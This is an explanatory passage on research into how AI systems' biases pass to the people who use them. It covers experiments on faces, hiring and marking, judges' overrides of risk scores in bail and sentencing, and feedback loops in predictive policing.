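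The exaggeration comes from the uncertain cases, so it should get worse as the training answers get noisier. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on two other sets of answers, both with a bias of three points. One set was correct except for 3% of answers, which the researchers had switched to "sad". The network learned to tell the faces apart, and its bias stayed at three points. The other set was random apart from a slight excess of "sad" answers. Nothing in the faces could help the network predict these answers, so it did best by answering "sad" every time, a bias of 50 points. People's real answers, which were right 63% of the time, were noisier than the first set but less noisy than the second.

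A simple formula describes the pattern. As in the model of staff skill, let z turn a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Let r be the correlation between what the network can detect in the faces and people's tendency to answer "sad". If both follow a bell curve, and the network always gives the likelier answer, then

z(network's share of "sad" answers) = z(people's share of "sad" answers) ÷ r.

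For people's 53.1%, z is about 0.077. With r at 0.9, the network answers "sad" 53.4% of the time and hardly adds to the bias. With r at 0.2 it reaches 65%, and with r at 0.05 it reaches 94%. (The 0.2 is chosen to match the experiment, so the match doesn't confirm the formula.)

This suggests that amplification will be greatest for decisions people make inconsistently, such as whom to hire, and smallest where the right answer is usually clear. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is for the program to give an accurate percentage, such as a 53% chance that people would call these faces sad. That passes on the original bias without enlarging it, but the benefit disappears if someone later turns every figure above 50% into a "yes".

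### People who copy people

Glickman and Sharot repeated the chain with people in the network's place, to test whether people pick up a bias from anyone whose answers they see often enough. Fifty participants studied 100 answers from the original group, and then each judged ten new groups of faces. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the people they had learned from. Another 50 people then did the task while seeing those participants' answers. The share of "sad" answers this second group gave went from 50.6% to 51.5%, a change that could easily be chance.

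However, the people in this comparison saw answers with a bias of only about 5 points, while the network's bias was 15. They also knew the answers came from people. To separate these influences, the researchers ran the last stage twice more, once with the network's answers falsely labelled as a person's and once with a person's answers falsely labelled as an AI's.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | Average rise in "sad" answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
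|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points | 11% |

Both the answers people saw and the label on those answers affected their judgments. People changed their own answers at least about twice as often when they thought an AI disagreed with them. They also took on a bias from human answers if they believed a machine had produced them. In that group, the share of "sad" answers rose from 49.0% at the start to 54.6% at the end, almost exactly the rate in the answers they were shown.

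Among people who thought they were seeing an AI's answers, the rise in bias was about 42% of the bias they were exposed to when the answers came from the network and 52% when they came from people. Among those who thought they were seeing a person's answers, it was 25% for the network's answers and 18% for people's. On these figures, the network influenced people more because its answers were more biased and people believed they came from a machine, not because its bias was easier to take on than a human bias of the same size. The percentages for answers that came from people are very imprecise, though, because they depend on small changes in groups of 50. Glickman and Sharot point out that a network answers more consistently than people do, which may make its bias easier to learn.

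### An accurate machine teaches too

In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates that were about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made errors of the same size in both directions. People had to decide how much weight to give each algorithm's answer before they saw it, so they had to rely on their general opinion of the algorithm.

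With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. The noisy algorithm produced no such shift. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The effects were larger in another group, where each person spent a whole session with one algorithm. The biased algorithm pushed their estimates up by about 5 points, only a fifth of its own bias, and the accurate one cut errors by 3.6 points.

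Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but relative to the baseline, both had influenced them equally. This makes sense if people learn from both in the same way but notice only the influence they approve of. The finding also means that asking supervisors whether a system has affected their judgement is a poor way to find out.

In *Beyond Isolation*, Von Felten (2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" for what happens when a biased person works with a biased system, and stresses that the two biases can reduce each other as well as add up. The dots experiment supports the possibility of reduction only when the algorithm is right, and a system known to be right every time would need little human supervision.

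### Pictures of financial managers

The tasks with faces and dots had correct answers, which made bias easy to measure but made the tasks rather artificial. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up about 44% of financial managers.

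Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black. They chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for a second and a half, and did the task again. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A comparison group, which saw abstract patterns instead, chose the white man 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterwards.

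In this experiment, people made their later choices without any AI output on the screen. But the researchers had told them the pictures showed financial managers, and some may have assumed they were meant to use this information. There is also no correct answer to which of six strangers is most likely to be a financial manager, so the experiment shows a shift towards a stereotype but can't show that people became less accurate.

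### After the AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias after the AI is taken away. Participants looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The AI was right about five kinds of sample and always wrong about a sixth, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

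In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten on which the AI was wrong. On these ten, students who had the AI averaged 2.2 errors, and those without it averaged 0.7. This is a fairly mild case of ordinary automation bias, since the students with the AI still got most of the ten right.

In the second experiment, with 199 adults, the AI stopped giving advice after 60 samples and people classified another 25 by themselves. While the AI was on, they misclassified 35% of the samples that it always got wrong. Once it was off, they misclassified 18%. The figures for people who never had the AI were 6% and 5%. Removing the advice cut the error rate by about half, but it remained well above the rate for people who never had the AI.

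A third experiment, with 197 people, found less improvement. People who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong while it was on and 33% wrong over the next 40 samples, without it. Others did the task alone first and got only 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% when the AI came on. About four in five participants in this experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

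Vicente and Matute considered two explanations for the lingering errors. People may need time to start paying attention again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from it. Slow readjustment would explain errors that faded over the later samples, but the errors in the third experiment showed no clear sign of fading.

The researchers also included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. Someone who has learned from the AI that 40% dark cells is enough for a positive result will call these positive too. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of the five even samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. In the third, the figures were 3.7 for people who had already used it and 2.7 for those who hadn't used it yet. Inattention alone would not push people in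 one direction, so some had probably learned the AI's rule.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of the error rate with the AI on was 39 percentage points, larger than the average. Some participants must have copied most of the AI's mistakes while many others copied few or none. A minority may therefore have inherited a lot of bias, rather than most participants inheriting a little.

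Vicente and Matute repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). In the third experiment, 243 adults classified 60 samples and then 25 more without help. People who had worked with the AI and received no warning about it got 35% of the critical samples wrong while it was on and 24% wrong afterwards. Those who never had the AI got 4% and 6% wrong. The effect therefore held up in a further sample, under a plan the researchers registered beforehand. But the task and the researchers were the same, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of judgement.

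Another group in that experiment had read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was on, they got 32% wrong, almost as many as the unwarned group, but once it was off they got only 15% wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. However, the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the warning may well have helped, but this experiment does not establish that it did. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 198 people, a similar warning reduced errors more clearly.

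### Racial bias in hiring recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied hiring, where bias would do obvious harm. They had 528 people choose job candidates for 16 occupations with a simulated language model, and signalled each candidate's race through names and membership of affinity groups. Some participants had no AI, some had one without racial bias, and others had one that recommended candidates because of their race. The biased AI's recommendations sometimes matched common stereotypes about race and occupation, and sometimes contradicted them.

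Wilson and Caliskan (2025), two members of the team, report in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that without an AI, people chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, people chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates instead, they chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. HR Dive reports that people matched the preferences of a moderately biased AI and were only slightly less biased than a severely biased one.

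Even people who rated the AI's advice as low in quality or unimportant to them shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

These effects are much larger than those in the face or tissue experiments, probably because the AI was choosing between equally qualified candidates. Letting the AI break a tie between them does the employer no harm, and no individual choice is a mistake. The bias exists only in the pattern across many choices. Participants had little chance to see that pattern because each completed only about three of the study's 1,526 hiring scenarios. A recruiter who used the same tool for a year would have a better chance of noticing it if she kept records and reviewed them.

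Overall totals can hide bias in a hiring tool. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes an analysis of a real hiring vendor's recommendations, which found that they put Black and Asian applicants at a significant disadvantage. It gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Averaged over all jobs, the two patterns cancel out and the tool looks fair.

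Bias in the hiring experiment fell by 13% when people first took an implicit association test, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The test is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily someone links a group of people with an idea, such as high status. It may have reminded participants that race was relevant, but such a reminder could easily wear off, and most of the bias remained even while the reminder was fresh.

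The results show how readily people will act on a biased recommendation. They don't show that anyone became more prejudiced, because people made these choices with the recommendations in front of them. A few minutes with an AI also seems unlikely to give someone a lasting preference for the group it favoured.

### First impressions of strangers

People in the hiring study followed the AI equally often whether or not it matched a stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) found some signs of resistance in a task where people already held a stereotype.

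The 782 participants, spread over four experiments, looked at photographs of young white men and women and picked the character traits that best fitted their first impression. Earlier volunteers had rated how strongly each trait was associated with men or women, so the researchers could score how stereotyped the choices were. Participants first judged 24 faces alone, and every group chose somewhat stereotyped traits. They then judged 24 new faces with what they believed was an AI's advice. In two experiments the advice was a set of highlighted traits. In the other two, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, had written a short description around traits the researchers supplied.

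Stereotyped advice made people's choices more stereotyped in all four experiments. Advice that described men with typically feminine traits and women with typically masculine ones reversed the original bias, and people chose more masculine traits for women than for men. Neutral advice removed the bias in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5 could reword the traits and people adopted fewer of them.

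Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads more easily when it agrees with a stereotype. In their second experiment, for example, people's final choices had 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice, but only 29% of the bias in the opposite advice. But this measure doesn't account for people's initial bias. If the advice had a bias of 100 in either direction, the first group ended at 46 and the second at −29. If both had started at about 8, they would have moved almost equally, by 38 and 37. The gap may therefore reflect a small stereotyped bias that people already had before they saw the advice.

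The researchers also found that people accepted masculine traits for women as readily as feminine ones, but were more reluctant to accept feminine traits for men. They suggest that decades of campaigning for equality have challenged stereotypes of women more than those of men.

The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, and nobody tested them without it afterwards. Choosing two highlighted words from a list of six is also very easy, and no choice could be wrong. The experiments therefore show that an AI can steer how people describe strangers in either direction, but not that it changed anyone's view of men and women.

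### Does the bias snowball?

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", in which small errors of judgement grow into much larger ones. This can only happen if people's own judgement changes and the change lasts long enough to influence later decisions. The studies differ widely in how closely they tested this.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Longest time since the last advice |
|---|---|---|
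| Glickman and Sharot, faces and dots | People's own answers between pieces of advice | Seconds |
| Glickman and Sharot, AI pictures | Choices after the pictures had gone | Next stage of the session |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023 | Answers with the AI off | The next 25 to 40 samples |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026 | Answers with the AI off | The next 25 samples |
| Wilson and colleagues | Choices with the advice on screen | None |
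| Allan and colleagues | Choices with the advice on screen | None |

None of these experiments tested anyone the next day. The 2026 online sessions took about 13 or 14 minutes in total, so the AI had been off for only a few minutes by the end. The 2023 paper says that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", which is much more than it showed. Glickman and Sharot more cautiously say that how long the effect lasts still needs research.

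A case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, hints at longer-lasting change outside the laboratory. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. But a case study can't rule out other reasons for the change, and learning a model's criteria is harmful only if the criteria are bad.

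The face experiment also tested only one cycle of the feedback loop. The bias grew from 3 points in the original answers to 15 in the network, and people who used the network had reached about 11 by the end. They were still less biased than the network, so the growth came from the network and the people adopted most of it. For the bias to keep growing, a second network would have to learn from those people's answers and exaggerate their bias again, but the researchers didn't train one.

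A longer test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have people use a biased system at work or in a laboratory for several weeks, test them without it a day, a week and a month later, and compare them with people who had used an unbiased system. Some participants should also learn the true outcomes of their decisions. The original volunteers in the face experiment lost most of their bias with practice, and people who find out when they are wrong might lose an inherited bias just as quickly.

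How long an inherited bias lasts matters most to an employer who wants to switch off a biased system. Removing the system solves most of the problem if the bias fades within an hour, but staff will go on making the system's mistakes if it lasts for months. While the system is running, though, a bank or a recruiter stores every decision, including those in which someone merely accepted the system's recommendation, so a bias can get into the records even if nobody's own judgement has changed.

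## How people choose which recommendations to override

People who work with a biased system don't accept everything it recommends. They can remove its bias by rejecting some of its advice, but they can also create a bias the algorithm didn't have if they reject advice more often for one group than for another (selective override).

### Equal scores, unequal decisions

Suppose a court uses a program that recommends whether to jail defendants before trial. It scores two groups of 1,000 people identically and recommends jail for 400 in each. Judges accept every recommendation to release, but they override 10% of the jail recommendations for group A and 30% for group B. They therefore jail 360 people from group A and 280 from group B, which makes people in group A 29% more likely to go to jail even though the program treated the groups alike.

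If the program recommends jailing a share h of a group, and judges override a share o of those recommendations, the group's jail rate is h × (1 − o). When h is the same for both groups, the gap between their jail rates is h times the difference in override rates, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. An auditor who examined only the program's scores would miss this gap.

The same override rates can also cancel out a bias. Suppose the program rightly recommends jail for 350 people in each group, but wrongly recommends it for another 100 in group B. If judges override 10% of the recommendations for group A and 30% of those for group B, 315 people in each group go to jail. But the judges may not have helped the right people. If they chose their 135 overrides in group B at random, only about 30 of the 100 wrongly flagged people would benefit, and the other 70 would still go to jail.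 To correct the program's errors as well as the totals, judges have to recognise which recommendations are wrong.

### Bail in Kentucky

Officials in Kentucky score each arrested person's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and tell the judge whether that risk is low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, which a defendant has to pay to get out of jail, for people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, before and after the change.

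Before the law took effect, judges did not require money bail from about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendation raised this share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference was statistically significant and appeared among people with identical risk scores, whom judges had previously treated similarly.

Most of the racial difference in who benefited from the advice came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less responsive to the advice in general. A judge's response was about 4 points weaker for each additional 10 points in the Black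 share of that judge's defendants.

A gap can arise this way even if every judge ignores race. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 people for whom the program recommends no money bail. One follows the advice 60% of the time, and 5% of her defendants are Black. The other follows it 30% of the time, and 40% of his defendants are Black. Together they spare 750 of 1,550 white defendants (48%) from money bail, but only 150 of 450 Black defendants (33%). Training these judges to treat defendants equally would not narrow the gap, because each already follows the advice at the same rate for Black and white defendants.

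Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright suggests that a recommendation gives them political cover. If someone they release commits a crime, they can share the blame with the legislature that wrote the recommendation. Judges in racially mixed counties may expect less of this protection. But the link between a judge's response and the race of the defendants was no longer significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about urban counties may explain it. The racial comparison is best treated as provisional. The introduction to Albright's 2025 revision focuses on the overall effect of the recommendations and does not mention it.

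Judges had many opportunities to choose which recommendations to override. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders outside the scheme as a control group. Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative in only 44% of cases.

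Judges' overrides helped young defendants. Young offenders are more likely to commit another crime, so the risk score counts youth heavily against them, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were six or seven percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid incarceration. The scheme still made young defendants four points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed it exactly.

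Whether this counts as correcting a bias depends on what a sentence is for. The score was not wrong about young people's risk, but judges apparently thought that young people were less to blame or that prison would do them more harm. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that judges overrode the score because they could predict reoffending better. The overrides were unrelated to a second risk score that the researchers built from court records, though that score left out anything judges noticed only in the courtroom. The scheme also produced no clear fall in reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall, so leniency towards the young was only part of the overrides' effect.

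The results on race are less clear. Statewide, the scheme had no detectable effect on the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, although the estimates could not rule out a 12% relative increase for Black defendants. In the courts that responded most to the scores, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward high-scoring Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this analysis exploratory, and judges who rely on a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

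The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the study compares defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than others', and young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter. The racial gap was about 15% without controlling for the judge, so most of it arose between defendants who had the same judge, unlike the gap in Kentucky. But Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had risk scores, and this comparison can't show how much of the gap came from how judges used the scores.

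A later study by Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges disproportionately rejected recommended alternatives to jail for Black defendants, and similar Black offenders served about a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac had found no significant racial difference in overrides of this recommendation, perhaps because they had fewer cases.

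Ho also found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted the recommended alternative to jail, compared with nearly 26% when the judge jailed them. He concludes that following the algorithm reduces reoffending. But the figures would be the same if judges had correctly identified the riskier people and jailed them, in which case many of the overrides were justified.

### Stereotypes in experiments

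Researchers can't show a judge in court the same defendant twice, once with a risk score and once without, so Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied the effect of scores in an experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). People recruited online predicted defendants' risk with or without an algorithm's score. The scores led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants were also poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy and their own. However, they weren't judges, and their answers didn't affect whether anyone went to jail.

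In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. In an experiment with 904 people, participants did so to about the same extent whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the tendency seems to be a general feature of how people take advice.

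Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the effect. They suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities, and an algorithm had helped to select whom to investigate. This explanation is plausible but untested. Civil servants might have resisted the stereotype before the scandal too. The study is weak evidence that officials follow stereotyped advice, because the participants who did so were members of the public.

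### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence in favour of human discretion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a program scores the family's risk and a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate.

For a time, a technical fault made the program show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the case. They did much better than the people in the heart-sound experiment, most of whom failed to notice that an AI had broken down completely.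 The hotline workers had the caller's account and the family's records to compare with the score, and they were doing a job they knew.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20% if it had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9% with workers making the decisions. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and tried to make up for the algorithm's limitations.

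A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that decisions were more accurate. Some of the families whom workers chose not to investigate may have needed help, and children may have been left in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues' result is therefore the stronger of the two, because it shows workers resisting scores that were known to be wrong.

### Teachers and harsh marks

People may also override a machine more readily when it errs in one direction than in the other. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own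 mark.

Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one, which they call the grading fairness gap. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if teachers thought an AI had given that mark. The 22% refers to the size of the gap, not the number of teachers who got the mark wrong. The experiment did not vary who the student was, so the figure does not measure a difference between groups of students.

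The effect is small in marks. Teachers were on average about 1.4 marks from the correct answer when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 when it was labelled as the AI's, a raw difference of 0.2, or about 14%. The 22% figure is based on a difference of 0.3, which the researchers calculated after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

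The mistakes should have been easy to correct, because teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Yet on average they corrected only about half of the three-mark error, whoever had supposedly made it. Teachers tended strongly to stay close to the suggested mark even without the AI label, and the label strengthened that tendency slightly.

The paper's explanation for the effect is less convincing than the effect itself. It attributes most of the difference to teachers considering the AI a more able marker when it was harsh. But it also reports that teachers rated human markers as more able in both situations, and teachers gave these ratings only after marking, when they may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

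This could still affect fairness between groups. If a marking program is too harsh on students who write in a second language and too lenient on everyone else, teachers who let the harsh marks stand will undo less of the harm to the second-language students.

### When discretion corrects a bias

In most comparisons of people's decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done, human discretion reduced the difference between groups.

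| Decision | Difference measured | Following the algorithm | People deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Kentucky | White defendants' advantage in avoiding money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Rise in incarceration of under-23s, relative to older defendants | 15 points | 4 points |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Rise in incarceration of Black defendants, relative to white | 3.7 points | No detectable change |
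| Child-welfare calls, Allegheny County | Gap in investigation rates between Black and white children | 20% | 9% |

The 3.7-point figure is uncertain, because it shrinks and loses statistical significance if, for some defendants, "following the algorithm" means a short jail term instead of none. Four comparisons from three places are also too few to establish a general rule, but their details suggest why the results differ.

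The most important condition for a good override is probably that the person has relevant information the algorithm lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes useful facts missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, from noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. A hotline worker who has heard a caller describe a child's home has evidence that can show a score is wrong. Someone who sees only a short profile and a score, like Green and Chen's participants, has little reason to override except a hunch, which can easily be based on a stereotype.

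It also helps if the person's leanings are opposite to the algorithm's. Virginia's judges tended to be lenient with young people, while youth counted against them in the score, so the two effects partly cancelled out. For Black defendants in the courts that responded most to the scores, the judges' leanings matched the scores, and the racial gap grew. Someone who has already absorbed the algorithm's bias is unlikely to correct it.

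Blame can distort overrides even when a reviewer is well informed and unprejudiced. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would have done no harm. Rejecting lenient advice is therefore safer for a judge than rejecting harsh advice. If this pressure varies from place to place, as Albright suspects, people will benefit less from the same lenient recommendation where the pressure is greater.

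Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, that judges override them often, and that there is little evidence on when overrides improve outcomes. Those outcomes often can't be observed. For example, nobody can see whether a person in jail would have committed a crime if released. A court or employer can at least record the recommendation, the final decision and who made it. If it stores only the decision, it can't distinguish the algorithm's bias from the reviewer's, and either bias may end up in the data used to train the next system.

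## How biased decisions return as training data

Biased decisions can distort the training data for the next algorithm, which may learn to copy them. The decisions may also have prevented anyone from seeing what would otherwise have happened, so the data would lack the evidence that the decisions were wrong.

### Copied decisions and missing outcomes

Suppose the bank trains its new program to predict whether an employee would approve an applicant. Each past decision is then a label, the answer the program is trained to give. If employees wrongly rejected five applicants in every hundred from one district, the program learns to reject similar people, and the data doesn't mark those rejections as mistakes.

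The bank could train the program to predict repayment instead. That avoids copying the employees' opinions, but the bank only knows whether people repay if it lends to them. Suppose it turned away 100 applicants from the district, 90 of whom would have repaid. The bank would not discover this mistake, because none of those 90 repayments would be in the data. If it is too generous to another district, however, it finds out when the loans go bad. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note that employers likewise see the performance only of people they hired, and that officials learn whether prisoners reoffend only if they release them.

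Complacency widens the gap. When an employee overrules a low score and approves the loan, she creates a repayment record that could show the score was wrong. If she stops opening files, the bank also loses these records, which were its only evidence about people with low scores. They were never a fair sample, since she probably overruled the program for the strongest applicants, and uneven overrides would leave some groups with fewer records.

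### Patrols that follow past patrols

Ensign and colleagues studied missing outcomes in predictive policing, where a program uses crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers discover crime only where they go, and the records of what they discover influence where they go next.

Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the matching district. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime.

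Suppose the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball for each. A day without a discovery changes nothing, so it is enough to follow the discoveries. They might go like this:

| Discovery | Chance that it is in A | District | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| 2nd | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| 3rd | 75% | B | 3, 2 |
| 4th | 60% | A | 4, 2 |
| 5th | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

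The officer will now go to A on 71% of days, although A has no more crime than B. Such an imbalance is not unusual, because every split of the first five discoveries is equally likely in this urn. The chance that all five are in the same district is one in three, compared with one in 16 if the officer tossed a coin each day.

District A's share of the patrols eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. One time in five, one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. The police would see nothing wrong, because most of the crime they record would be in that district too.

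If the urn starts with many balls, the outcome depends less on chance and more on the starting mix. Ensign and colleagues considered two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If the districts had equal crime, the urn would stay close to the original split and send about 62% of patrols to the first, so an old bias in the records would persist at about the same size.

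Even a small difference in crime between A and B makes one area's share of patrols grow. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair division would send 52.4% of patrols to B. If patrols start out evenly split, B produces 52.4% of new discoveries, which matches its fair share. But once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8% of discoveries, and its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model, every patrol eventually goes to B.

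If neither district gains an early lead by chance, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour needs more than 30 billion discoveries before B has 90% of the balls, because each new ball changes the proportions less than the last. Real programs give more weight to recent crimes, so Ensign and colleagues also ran a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They used estimates of actual drug use in the two Oakland districts, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the district with more use. Over 1,000 simulated days, that district's share approached 100%. Removing old records should speed up the process, since new discoveries then count for more, although the researchers report similar results without it.

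Residents also report crimes, no matter where the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example with 10% and 11%, which is close to the fair share and far from 100%. But the formula assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report crime. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program that many US police forces have used, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

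### Allowing for where the police went

Suppose the officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and discovers a crime on one in ten days in each. The records then show nine crimes in A and one in B. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovery with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. On average, this removes 90% of the nine crimes in A and 10% of the one in B, leaving 0.9 in each.

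The police could instead keep every record and divide each district's count by its share of patrols. Nine records from a district with 90% of patrols and one record from a district with 10% would then both count as 10. Statisticians weight survey responses in the same way when some people were more likely than others to be asked.

With the correction, the simulated patrols moved towards the right shares. The correction also worked on PredPol without any change to the program, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. A bank could do something similar by lending to a small random sample of applicants with low scores and giving their repayment records extra weight, though some of these loans would go bad.

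The correction requires at least a few patrols everywhere, because a district with no records has nothing to reweight. It also adjusts only for how often officers visit a district, not for what they do there. If they search twice as many people per visit in A, they will find more crime there, and the corrected data will still make A look worse. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries don't reflect the true crime rate.

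### Simulations of two cities

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared the city's police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly evenly spread across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

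Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to PredPol's published algorithm and noted where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This disparity reproduced the pattern in the existing records. It involved no feedback, because the simulated patrols had not yet added anything to those records.

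To test for feedback, the researchers assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between the places it had targeted and the rest of the city. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation can't show whether officers really find that much more crime.

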